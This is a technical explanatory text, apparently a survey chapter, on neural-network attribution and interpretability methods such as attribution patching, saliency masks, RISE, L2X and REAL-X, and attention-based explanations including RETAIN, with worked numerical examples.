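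One suspected cause of attribution patching's errors was layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations according to their overall spread, so that changing one value affects the rest. Nanda had called it "a particularly thorny nonlinearity". *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this by comparing the language model GPT-2 Small with a version retrained to work without layer normalisation. The estimates were not significantly more accurate in the retrained model, even at the points between layers where attribution patching usually does badly, so normalisation is not the main cause of the errors there.

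Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, divide the error into the next term of the Taylor series and a remainder:

true effect = estimate + ½ × H × (a′ − a)² + remainder

H is the second derivative of the score with respect to the component's activation, or a matrix of second derivatives if the activation is a vector. The curvature of the component's own activation function is easy to compute, but it is a poor substitute for H. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it, so most of the error in the estimates comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change. Correcting the estimates with the local value produced errors of more than 750%, worse than no correction.

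Zhang and Wang compute the second-order term from the whole network. They also propose dividing the change from a to a′ into several steps and correcting the estimate at each one. By completeness, integrated gradients along the same line gives the exact effect of a single component if the steps are small enough. For the attention example, the methods give:

| method | estimated change |
|---|---|
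| attribution patching | −0.066 |
| with the second-order term | −0.394 |
| five steps, each with a second-order term | −0.994 |
| integrated gradients, five points | −0.980 |
| activation patching (true effect) | −0.987 |

One correction recovers less than half of the change, because the curve bends too much for a single expansion. Five steps are enough for either method. The first-order estimate may also be unreliable when the second-order term is large by comparison. Here that term is about five times as large, so the estimate is unreliable. On a plateau of a ReLU network, however, the correction would add nothing. The method suits most current language models better, because their activation functions are smooth.

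In real models, the stepwise correction with five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. In the hardest setting among smaller models, it was more accurate than integrated gradients while using less than a third of the compute, though with equal compute its advantage was only 1.2 percentage points. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 days of GPU time per task on models with 8 billion parameters or more.

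These comparisons leave out the simplest alternative, running one forward pass with the copied activation, which gives a component's exact effect. The second-order term takes one forward and two backward passes, so a correction saves computation only if one calculation can be used for many components.

### Learning the errors from a few measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses the computation for activation patching instead. It patches a small sample of components and uses the errors in their attribution patching estimates to correct the estimates for the others. This works only if the errors have a pattern. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and the errors for a given component usually had the same sign across prompts.

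On a single prompt, the method adds the median error of the sample to every estimate it has not checked. If the sampled errors are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, each unchecked estimate rises by 0.2. The method then uses its remaining computation to patch the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced error by a useful but modest 17% to 26% compared with using all the computation to patch the largest estimates.

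Corrections learned from earlier prompts helped more. On a task of completing factual statements, they reduced the error in each component's average effect by 75% to 79%. The initial measurements are projected to save more computation than they require within a few thousand prompts, so the approach suits large surveys of a model better than explaining one answer. The same results are a reason not to trust averages of uncorrected estimates, because the errors usually have the same sign and so don't cancel out as the number of prompts grows.

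Zhang and colleagues also caution that accurate effects for individual components do not guarantee a faithful account of how they work together. Activation patching changes one component at a time, so it can miss redundant components, as leave-one-out does. Later components can also compensate for the patched one. In either case, a method that reproduces activation patching perfectly would assign effects close to zero to components that did contribute.

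### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Neurons are hard to use in explanations because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally each feature has one recognisable meaning, such as a type of praise. Researchers can then attribute an output to features instead of neurons.

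In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested such attributions against interventions. They used GPT-2 Small and an autoencoder with 32,768 features for one of its layers. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and explained its predictions with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input. To measure a feature's effect on GPT-2 itself, they increased the feature's activation, a procedure called steering, and recorded the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus that of "awful".

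With a linear probe, all three attribution methods give identical results. Across 116 features, the size of the average attribution had a rank correlation of 0.256 with the size of the steering effect. With signs included, the correlation was −0.054, indistinguishable from zero. The attributions therefore gave a weak indication of which features mattered, but no indication of whether a feature pushed the model towards "wonderful" or "awful". Results were similar when the probe was a small neural network. The three methods can differ with such a probe, but they still agreed with one another (0.42 to 0.80) much better than with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that any of them is faithful.

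The study is weaker evidence against the attribution methods themselves. For a linear probe, the attributions have no Taylor error, but they explain the probe's output, while steering measures the effect on GPT-2's output. A probe can rely on a feature that GPT-2 does not use to choose its next word.

Averaging over sentences also makes the directional result hard to interpret. For a linear probe, a feature's average attribution is

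probe weight × (mean activation in the test sentences − mean activation in the reference sentences)

Both groups of sentences come from the same dataset, so the difference between their means is mostly chance. If a feature has a weight of 2 and a test mean of 0.51, its attribution is 0.02 with a reference mean of 0.50 and −0.02 with a reference mean of 0.52. The sign is nearly random, so we would expect a directional correlation near zero even if GPT-2 used the features exactly as the probe does. The probe's weights do not have this problem, and their directional correlation with steering was 0.410.

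The experiment more relevant to explaining single predictions computed attributions for 100 sentences one at a time and compared them with the effect of switching features off. Among the features active in a sentence, the directional correlation was 0.144 with the linear probe, compared with −0.311 for the averaged attributions. So the attributions for a single sentence carried a little information about direction.

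Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to change their sentiment and checked whether attributions picked out the features whose activation had changed. When the edit added a positive or negative clause, a changed feature outranked an unchanged one 79% of the time. When the edit deleted the sentiment word, this happened 52% of the time, which is close to chance. They suggest that a deletion affects many features, each too slightly to detect.

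### Attribution graphs

The attribution graphs that Anthropic published in 2025 explain a language model's own output without a probe. They trace an answer through features in successive layers, with an arrow wherever one feature influences another. To keep these influences simple, the method replaces the model's feed-forward blocks with features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. It also fixes the attention weights and layer normalisation's divisors at their values on the actual prompt.

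With these values fixed, the only operations between one feature and the next are multiplication by constants and addition. A feature's input is therefore a linear function of the active features before it. Each arrow's strength is an activation times a gradient, and because the function is linear, these products add up exactly to the feature's input, apart from a constant. The features still have a nonlinear activation function, so the arrows describe how one feature influences the next, not how changing a feature would affect the final answer.

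Holding the attention weights fixed, as CP-LRP does, means that only the values get credit. In the earlier attention example, the weights were 0.75 and 0.25, the values were 4 and −4, and the output was 2. Suppose one word in the prompt is the reason the weights are not the other way round. Without that word, the output would be −2, but the word gets no credit in the graph, which is computed with the weights held fixed. The graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model attended to those positions.

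The replacement features also reproduce the feed-forward blocks imperfectly. The graph adds the missing part back as an error term so that its output matches the model's, but does not explain that term. The graph also omits features that another feature kept inactive, even if their inactivity determined the answer. Finally, an intervention on the real model can change the attention weights that the graph holds fixed. Anthropic's researchers therefore treated the graphs as hypotheses and tested them by changing features in the original model and checking whether later features and the output changed as predicted.

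## Saliency masks: searching for the part of the input that decides the output

Taylor methods estimate how the score would respond to a change in the input, while in occlusion, researchers change the input and measure the response. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photo of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top prediction became "tennis ball". In a photo of a car, the prediction was most sensitive to the wheel, although the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to the lettering.

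The result depends on the size of the square. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found 35 a good compromise between sharp and smooth maps. But a single square can't cover two separate objects. If a photograph shows two dogs and either is enough for the prediction, covering one at a time may change nothing. Leave-one-out has the same weakness. Testing every pair of positions on a 14 by 14 grid would take 19,110 runs, and larger groups soon become impossible to test exhaustively.

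### Optimising a mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for the region instead. Their mask gives each pixel a weight m between 0 and 1:

masked pixel = m × original value + (1 − m) × replacement value

The replacement can be a constant colour or random noise. A third option is to blur the image, more strongly where m is lower. Gradient descent then adjusts all the weights together to minimise

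λ1 × amount deleted + λ2 × roughness + score after masking

The amount deleted is the sum of 1 − m over all pixels, so this term favours small deletions. Roughness measures how much m differs between neighbouring pixels. The score is the probability of the class, averaged over small random shifts of the image relative to the mask. The constants λ1 and λ2 weight the first two terms.

If the replacement is black, masking multiplies each pixel by its weight, so the gradient of the score with respect to the weights at the unmasked image is gradient times input. An optimiser that started there would first follow gradient times input, then recompute the gradient as the image changed. In the small network f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), this gradient is zero at (1, 1), so the search would never delete anything. Fong and Vedaldi start from a central circle just large enough to suppress the score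 by 99%, which moves the starting point off the plateau.

Anyone can check a mask by editing the image. In a photograph of a truck, a competing method highlighted the back bumper, but editing that area raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. Editing a box based on the optimised mask lowered the probability substantially. For "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce, and direct edits confirmed that the spoon mattered more. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that the training images for this class contain more spoons than jars.

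### Destroying the score and preserving it

A mask can also show the smallest region that preserves the score. The search then minimises a constant times the amount of input kept, minus the score. The two goals can produce different masks.

| score at (1, 1) | smallest deletion that destroys the score | smallest region that preserves it |
|---|---|---|
| the small network (either feature is enough) | both features | either feature |
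| x1·x2 (both features are needed) | either feature | both features |

The small network has more than one smallest preserving mask. Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.7) all keep the score at 1 and have the same total. The starting point of the search determines which one the user sees. In the loan example, a preserving mask might show only the existing debt, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the postcode played no part. A destroying mask would include both. For the product, the destroying mask can instead leave out a feature that mattered.

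Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, found a similar contrast in a photograph of several seals. Part of one seal's face, with whiskers, was enough for the classifier to be over 90% confident, but preventing a confident classification required removing a much larger region. They prefer a mask that lets the classifier recognise the object from the selected region but not from the rest of the image. For both the small network and the product, such a mask must include both features, so it is unique in each case but doesn't show whether the features are redundant or complementary.

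### Fixing the area

The constants λ1 and λ2 have no natural values because probability, the amount of image deleted and roughness have no common unit. In the small network, if we ignore roughness, deleting both features adds a penalty of 2λ1 and lowers the score from 1 to 0. The best mask therefore deletes both features if λ1 is below 0.5 and neither if it is above 0.5, although the network is the same.

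In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) fix the mask's area instead. For each of several areas, they search for the smooth mask that gives the highest score when everything outside it is blurred. They then report the smallest area at which the score reaches that of the original image.

To make the mask cover a chosen area, the program sorts the mask's weights and compares them with a target list that has the required number of zeros followed by the required number of ones. For a mask of four pixels with an area of 50%, the sorted weights might be 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The target is 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the sum of squared differences is 0.10. A large penalty on this sum pushes the weights towards the target. The size of the penalty doesn't need careful tuning, because the constraint should hold almost exactly.

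Such a mask also implies that no smaller region would have preserved the score, but only if the search found the best mask of each size, which gradient descent cannot guarantee. Fong and colleagues tried only six mask sizes, from 5% to 80% of the image. Even a perfect search doesn't rule out a different region of the same size that works equally well.

They expected larger masks to give higher scores, and this held for 98.45% of the images in a standard validation set. That figure probably overstates how often this holds, because they compared only masks smaller than the smallest sufficient one. With these six areas, an image passes automatically if a mask covering 5% or 10% of it was sufficient.

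Keeping only about 15% of a porcupine photograph gave a higher "porcupine" score than the whole image did, presumably because the mask hid evidence against "porcupine". A preserving mask can therefore make a prediction look better supported than it was, since the search favors masks that hide contrary evidence.

### Averaging over random masks

RISE avoids optimisation. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, run the network on thousands of randomly masked copies of an image and calculate

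importance of a pixel = average score over the masks that keep it

This makes RISE a black-box method, like LIME and SHAP.

In the small network, if each feature has an even chance of being kept, the four possible masks give scores of 0, 1, 1 and 1. Both masks that keep x1 give a score of 1, so x1 has an importance of 1, as does x2. RISE therefore detects the redundant features that leave-one-out misses. But a third feature that the network ignores would get 0.75, the average over all masks, so importance values are meaningful only relative to that average. For x1·x2, each feature gets 0.5 and an ignored feature would get 0.25. The difference is 0.25 in both cases, so RISE does not distinguish redundancy from complementarity either.

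For photographs, Petsiuk and colleagues drew random 7 by 7 masks, enlarged them smoothly to the size of the image and shifted them at random. Enlarging the masks creates weights between 0 and 1, so a pixel's saliency can no longer be interpreted exactly as an average over the masks that include it, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, but sampling error still left some maps noisy, especially when objects varied in size.

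The maps can help diagnose mistakes. When ResNet-50 predicted a cow in a photograph of sheep, the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. In a test that removed pixels from ResNet-50's images in order of importance, the average class probability during removal was 0.108 for RISE, 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for a sliding occlusion square. Lower is better, but RISE has some advantage in this test because, like the test, it measures the effect of blacking out pixels.

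### Networks that produce masks

Optimising a mask takes hundreds of passes through the network for every image. Dabkowski and Gal instead train a second network to produce the mask in one pass, at more than 100 images per second. This second network's training objective combines the mask's smoothness and size with the classifier's probabilities for the kept region and for the rest of the image.

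At first, the mask network always masked the dominant object, whichever class it was supposed to explain. Dabkowski and Gal therefore gave it a false class in 30% of training cases and penalised any mask it produced for that class. With ResNet-50 as the classifier, boxes around the masks failed to match the object in 36.7% of images, compared with 34.3% for a system trained on object locations.

This is impressive localisation but weaker evidence of faithfulness. The mask network is built on a ResNet-50 already trained to recognise objects, even when the classifier being explained is the older AlexNet. Some of the masks' sharp outlines may therefore come from the mask network's earlier training instead of from what the classifier used.

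For text, Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola proposed a related design in 2016. One network selects a few words, called a rationale, from a document, and a second network makes the prediction from those words alone. The two networks train together, with penalties for long or scattered selections. Unlike the methods above, this design builds the explanation into the model. The rationale appears faithful by construction, because the second network never receives the other words. But the first network reads the whole document, and its choice of words can carry information beyond the words themselves.

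### Masks that act as adversarial patterns

A mask can change the score without hiding any recognisable part of the image. One of Fong and Vedaldi's early masks drew swirls along the rim of a cup. Another added sharp patterns to the sky instead of removing the pole it was supposed to delete. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that alters a photograph of a tabby cat almost invisibly but stops the classifier from recognising the cat.

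The size penalty does not prevent this. Suppose an image has 50,176 pixels, and blacking out a single pixel raises a logit by 0.02 for half of them and lowers it by 0.02 for the other half. Dimming only the pixels that lower the logit by 1% each reduces it by 25,088 × 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 5, if the effects add up, and deletes a total of 0.5% of the image.

Fong and Vedaldi therefore optimise a coarse mask of 28 by 28 weights and enlarge it. Neighbouring pixels then have similar weights, so their opposite effects in the example would largely cancel. The roughness penalty has the same effect, and the random shifts prevent the mask from depending on exact pixel positions. Blurring also helps because it creates fewer sharp edges than replacing pixels with a constant colour or noise.

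To check the result, they smoothed the masks further, turned them into simple on-off shapes and applied them to 5,000 images. The scores fell quickly with all three kinds of replacement, although the optimisation had used only blur. This is good evidence that the masks marked important regions rather than fragile patterns. However, the method lost detail and often failed to highlight very small objects.

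### Masked inputs unlike the training data

Even a smooth mask creates an image unlike those the network was trained on. The pixels that replace the masked region can also add evidence for a class. Dabkowski and Gal point out that a green patch may suggest grass and so raise the probability of "giraffe". Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background may look like a balloon. Blurring avoids sharp edges but removes little information from scenes such as a seashore, and a good classifier can often infer a small blurred detail from its surroundings.

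One remedy is to vary the replacement. Dabkowski and Gal use a blurred image half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise, so the mask network cannot exploit one kind of replacement. This reduces the effect of any particular replacement, but the resulting images are still artificial.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, instead train a new network on inputs with randomly hidden features, so that its training data includes masked inputs. This network is trained on the true labels, so it estimates how well the visible features predict the label. This is useful for learning about the data, but it doesn't show how the original network used those features. Training the new network to imitate the original network's outputs would come closer to showing this.

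Sarpong and Commey distinguish replacing hidden features with reference values from averaging over their likely values given the visible features. The two methods agree only if the features are independent. Suppose that a third feature x3 always equals x1 in the data, but the network ignores x3. If x3 = 1, then x1 must also be 1, so under the second method a mask that keeps only x3 preserves the score. Under the first method, x3 has no effect, but the network may have to be evaluated on combinations of features that never occur. The first method may still be better for an auditor who wants to know which features the model uses.

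### Answers encoded in the mask

Training a selector and a predictor together also makes masked inputs familiar to the predictor, but the selector's choice of which parts to reveal can then encode the answer. Jethani and colleagues demonstrate this with L2X, a 2018 method of this kind. When they limited its selector to a single pixel of a handwritten digit, the predictor still identified 96.0% of digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network given whole images.

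One pixel cannot contain that much information about a digit's shape, but its position can identify the digit. The selector takes the whole image as input, so it can classify the image as a 7 and select the pixel whose position stands for 7. The 784 pixels provide more than enough positions for ten digits. Jethani and colleagues prove that when the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the joint objective needs no more than one selected feature. A text selector could similarly encode sentiment by keeping the first word of positive reviews and the last word of negative ones.

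To expose the code, they gave the selected pixels to a separate network that had been trained only on randomly masked digits. This network had had no chance to learn the code, and its accuracy was 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Retraining a network on the selected pixels would not reveal the code, because the network could learn it too.

Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor with random masks and trains the selector to find a small set of features from which this predictor can identify the class. The predictor classified 93.8% of digits correctly and the separate network 86.7%, a much smaller gap than L2X's.

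A jointly trained selector can also omit features that determine which other features matter. For example, in patients with chest pain, a heart scan may be the best guide to the risk of death if the level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, while a chest X-ray may be more informative if the level is normal. The selector can read the troponin level and show the predictor only the relevant image, so the explanation leaves out troponin. In three simulated datasets with such a feature, REAL-X always selected it, while L2X selected it between 24% and 62% of the time. But REAL-X selected more irrelevant features than INVASE, another joint method. In one dataset, these made up 10.7% of REAL-X's selections, compared with 1.3% of INVASE's.

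Two radiologists ranked four methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays and gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08. They judged whether the selected areas were sufficient for a diagnosis, so the result mainly concerns plausibility. REAL-X doesn't prevent one-sided selection. If a positive review contains both "superb" and "dreadful", the selector can show only "superb". The predictor interprets the word correctly, but the user doesn't see the evidence against the prediction.

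A fixed classifier, as in Dabkowski and Gal's method, cannot learn a code, but it may respond unpredictably to masked inputs if it was not trained on them. A classifier trained along with the masks avoids this problem but may learn a code.

### Masks over a language model's components

Researchers also learn masks over a model's internal components, such as neurons, attention heads and the connections between them. Earlier versions typically needed a penalty on the mask's size and a separate mask for every size of interest. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, avoid both by learning one score per component. At each training step, the program chooses at random how many components, k, to keep. It then adds the same constant c to every score s and converts the result into a weight:

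weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s + c)))

The program sets c so that the weights add up to k. For three components with scores of 2, 0 and −2, k = 1 gives weights of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and k = 2 gives about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. The order is the same for every k, so a single training run ranks all the components.

A component with a weight below 1 outputs a mixture of its own activation and its activation on a contrasting prompt. As in activation patching, the replacement comes from a real prompt, but the mixture may still differ from what the later layers normally receive. Gradient descent adjusts the scores so that the model still favours its original answer. After one step of plain gradient descent, the scores match, on average, a form of integrated gradients. Further training improves on that method by optimising the goal directly.

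All prompts in the training dataset share these scores, so the method is better at explaining how a model performs a task than why it gave a particular answer. Arora and colleagues also apply the method to weights to find which fine-tuning changes are responsible for a behaviour.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests whether the top-ranked components reproduce a model's behaviour. It measures how strongly the kept components favour the original answer over an alternative, with the full model's result set to 1. The method scored 5.6 and the runner-up scored 1.95. The components it selected therefore favoured the answer much more strongly than the whole model did, just as the masked porcupine scored higher than the full photograph. The method has an advantage on this benchmark because it maximises the same quantity during training. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure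 has no upper limit, and they add a second measure that counts only how often the kept components still favour the original answer.

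## Attention in recurrent networks as a built-in explanation

Unlike masks, attention weights need no separate search. Many early examples come from recurrent networks, which update their hidden state after each element of a sequence:

new hidden state = f(current element, previous hidden state)

The function f is the same at every step, so the network can read sequences of any length. In the simplest versions, the influence of early elements tends to fade as the sequence gets longer. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reduces this problem with a separate memory and three gates:

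new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × candidate

new hidden state = output gate × tanh(new memory)

The network computes the candidate and the gates from the current element and the previous hidden state. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Suppose one entry of the memory is 2, its forget gate is 0.9, its input gate is 0.5 and the candidate is −0.4. The new memory is 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 1.6, and with an output gate of 0.5 the hidden state is 0.5 × tanh(1.6) ≈ 0.46. A forget gate of 1 and an input gate of 0 would leave the memory unchanged, which lets an LSTM carry information over many steps.

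### Additive attention

Early neural translation systems used one recurrent network to compress a sentence into a single vector and another, the decoder, to write the translation from it. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that one vector could not hold a long sentence. Their decoder draws on the hidden states of all the source words instead. For each word it writes, it takes three steps:

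1. Score each hidden state hj: ej = v · tanh(W s + U hj)
2. Convert the scores into attention weights a1, a2, … with a softmax.
3. Take the weighted average: context vector = a1h1 + a2h2 + …

Here s is the decoder's hidden state before it writes the word, and training determines v, W and U. The name additive attention comes from the sum inside the tanh. For example, scores of 2, 0.75 and 0.05 give weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

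Attention improved the translations considerably. Among networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the one with attention scored 26.75 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 17.82 for the one without. The performance of the network with attention also did not fall on sentences of 50 words or more.

### Why the weights look like explanations

The weights form a table with a row for each translated word and a column for each source word. In Bahdanau and colleagues' examples, the table resembles the word alignments a translator might draw, although the network was given no alignments to learn from. When the network translated "European Economic Area" into French, the weight for "zone" was on "Area", and the weights for the next two words moved backwards through the English phrase. For "the man", the weights for the French article "l'" were on both English words,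 which makes sense because the form of the article depends on the noun.

*Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) applied the same idea to image captions. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a 14 by 14 grid of vectors, and an LSTM writes the caption, with a new set of 196 attention weights for each word. The weights are enlarged and blurred to form a heatmap over the photograph. Xu and colleagues report that these maps agree strongly with human intuition, and also use the maps to investigate mistakes. In a wrong caption about a man talking on his phone, for instance, the map shows which region had the most weight when the network wrote "phone".

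The evidence in both papers shows that the weights match what people expect, which supports their plausibility rather than their faithfulness. The captioning network also has two features that make its maps harder to interpret. One version multiplies the whole context vector by a gate that the map does not show. If this gate is 0.1, a region with a weight of 0.8 has an effective weight of only 0.08. Training also penalises the network unless each region's weights add up to about 1 over the whole caption, so some regions may receive weight because of the penalty and not because the word depends on them.

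### Attention weight and contribution

A position's attention weight can differ from its contribution to the score, even in a simple model. Suppose a classifier reads the three-word review "film superb slow" and computes its score as a linear function of the context vector. Each position then contributes its attention weight multiplied by the score the classifier would produce if that position's hidden state received all the weight.

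| position | attention weight | score with all the weight | contribution | fall in score if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | −0.75 |
| superb | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| slow | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

The contributions add up to the score of 0.42. "Film" has the largest weight, but "superb" contributes almost six times as much. Attention weights are never negative, so the weight of "slow" can't show that the word counts against a positive review.

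The last column gives the result of removing one position and letting the softmax divide its weight among the other two, with the hidden states unchanged. Removing "film" raises the score to 1.17, because most of its weight goes to "superb", which adds more to the score for the same weight. So although "film" has a small positive contribution, its leave-one-out value is large and negative.

Even the contributions belong to positions rather than words. Bahdanau and colleagues join the hidden states of two recurrent networks, one reading forwards and one backwards. They state that each joined state contains information about the whole sentence, with a focus on nearby words. In "not good", the state at "good" may already reflect the negation.

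A word's contribution can differ greatly from that of its position. Suppose that each state in the example is the word's own value plus half of the previous state. The states 0.1, 2.0 and −0.5 then come from word values of 0.1, 1.95 and −1.5. "Slow" itself contributes 0.1 × −1.5 = −0.15, but its position contributes only 0.1 × −0.5 = −0.05, because the state there also includes half of the state for "superb". Real recurrent networks are nonlinear, so the words can't be separated as simply.

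### RETAIN

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, designed a network for medical records that avoids this mixing. Standard attention uses a recurrent network to produce the vectors and a simpler network to weight them. RETAIN does the reverse. A patient's record is a sequence of visits, each with a list of codes for diagnoses, medications and procedures, and the network processes it in five steps:

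1. It turns each visit j into a vector vj, the sum of one embedding ek for each code k in the visit. This step is linear and uses no other visit.
2. A recurrent network reads the visit vectors from the latest to the earliest. A softmax over its outputs gives each visit a weight aj.
3. A second recurrent network, also reading backwards, gives each visit a vector of variable weights bj, with entries between −1 and 1.
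4. The context vector is the sum over visits of aj × (bj ⊙ vj), where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.
5. The score is u · context vector + c, where u and c are learned constants. A logistic function turns it into a probability.

Because the recurrent networks read the record backwards, the weights can change as the record grows. If they read forwards, the first visit would get the same variable weights and the same score before the softmax at every later prediction.

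The contribution formula follows by substitution. Putting step 4 into step 5 gives

score = c + sum over visits of aj × u · (bj ⊙ vj)

Each vj is the sum of xjk × ek over the codes, where xjk is 1 if visit j contains code k and 0 otherwise. Everything after step 1 is a weighted sum of these vectors, so the score splits into one term per code and visit:

contribution of code k at visit j = aj × u · (bj ⊙ ek) × xjk

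For example, suppose that a patient has two visits, that u is (2, 1) and that c is −3.

| code | visit | embedding | variable weights | visit weight | contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| skin disorder | earlier | (1, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| irregular heartbeat | latest | (2, −1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| heart valve disease | latest | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The irregular heartbeat contributes 0.8 × (2 × 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 × −1) = 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. The contributions add up to 2.1, so the score is −0.9 and the predicted risk is 29%. The same code can contribute different amounts at different visits. With the latest visit's weights, the skin disorder would contribute 1.2 instead of 0.1.

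The formula also satisfies completeness, meaning that the contributions add up exactly to the difference between the patient's score and the score of an empty record. If the visits contained no codes, every vj would be zero and the score would be c, whatever the weights.

### The heart-failure study

Choi and colleagues used records from Sutter Health, a Californian health system, covering 263,683 patients and 14,366,030 visits. To predict heart failure, they selected 3,884 patients who developed it and 28,903 controls, and gave the models the codes from the 18 months before the diagnosis. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random control.

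| model | AUC |
|---|---|
| logistic regression | 0.790 |
| network with one hidden layer, no visit order | 0.826 |
| recurrent network with standard attention | 0.862 |
| plain recurrent network | 0.871 |
| RETAIN | 0.871 |

Each figure has a standard deviation of about 0.008, so RETAIN and the plain recurrent network are indistinguishable. Logistic regression received only the number of times each code occurred, so much of its disadvantage may come from losing the order of the visits. On a second task, predicting the diagnoses at a patient's next visit, RETAIN's ten most likely diagnoses included 67.7% of the correct ones, compared with 69.1% for the plain recurrent network. RETAIN's simpler structure therefore led to little or no loss of accuracy.

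The evidence on explanations is much more limited, since it comes from one patient. The patient had skin problems for some time, then an irregular heartbeat, heart valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries, and finally a diagnosis of heart failure. RETAIN predicted a risk of 24.7%. The early skin codes contributed little and the recent heart codes contributed most, as a doctor would expect. When Choi and colleagues reversed the order of the visits, the heart codes contributed less and the risk fell to 9.0%. This second result is more informative because it shows that the prediction depends on the order of events, which code counts cannot represent.

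### Holding the weights fixed

The formula describes the effect of a code only if the visit weights and variable weights stay fixed, but both recurrent networks compute these weights from the same codes. In the two-visit example, the formula predicts that deleting the irregular heartbeat will lower the score by 1.2. If the deletion also lowers the latest visit's weight from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises the earlier one's to 0.6, the other two codes then contribute 0.3 and 0.4, and the score falls by 1.4.

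A code can affect the prediction even if its contribution is zero. With the latest visit's weights, a medication with the embedding (1, −2) would contribute 0.8 × (2 × 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 × −2) = 0. It would still be an input to both recurrent networks and could change the weights of every other code. The contribution omits this effect because it holds the attention weights fixed, as CP-LRP does.

In a real example, Choi and colleagues added two medications for the irregular heartbeat to the heart-failure patient's record, and the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 21.7%. The medications had negative contributions, but the positive contributions of the valve disease and the irregular heartbeat at the last visit also shrank. Part of the medications' effect therefore appears in the formula as a change in the contributions of other codes. The comparison shows only how the model responds to medication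 codes, so Choi and colleagues go too far when they suggest that the lower prediction shows how proper medication can reduce a patient's risk.

Once the weights are known, RETAIN shows exactly how much each recorded code contributes to the score, but not why the weights have those values. Standard attention shows less, because its weights apply to hidden states that each mix several codes.

### Later clinical uses

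RETAIN remains in use. *RetainVis* (2018) extended it and built an interactive tool for exploring medical records on the result, and *Bridging data gaps of rare conditions in ICU* includes it among the standard models for comparison. In *TA‐RNN*, Al Olaimat, Bozdag and Saeed (2025) combine two levels of attention with information about the time between visits to predict which patients with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease.

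*RePrompT* (2026) and *RASPER* (2026) use RETAIN to turn a patient's coded record into a vector for a larger system, which in *RePrompT* includes a large language model. The contribution formula can still divide this vector among the codes, but it cannot divide the language model's answer among them because it requires the score to be a linear function of the context vector.

Some descriptions of attention in medicine claim more than the mathematics supports. The survey *Time-Aware and Power-Law Retention Gating Mechanisms in LSTMs* discusses a network that averages an LSTM's memories with weights that combine attention and the time since each event. According to the survey, these weights show "exactly which past events and time intervals drove each prediction". But an LSTM's memory at one event contains information from earlier events, so the weights cannot exactly separate the events' effects.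 *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* more cautiously notes that researchers dispute the reliability of attention weights as explanations. One reason is that Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, found only a modest correlation between attention weights and gradients in LSTMs.

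### Tests of RETAIN's explanations

*Uncertainty-Aware Attention for Reliable Interpretation and Prediction* (2018) asked clinicians which variables matter and found that a variant of RETAIN that also estimates the uncertainty of each attention weight matched their choices better than RETAIN-style attention did. This comparison again measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

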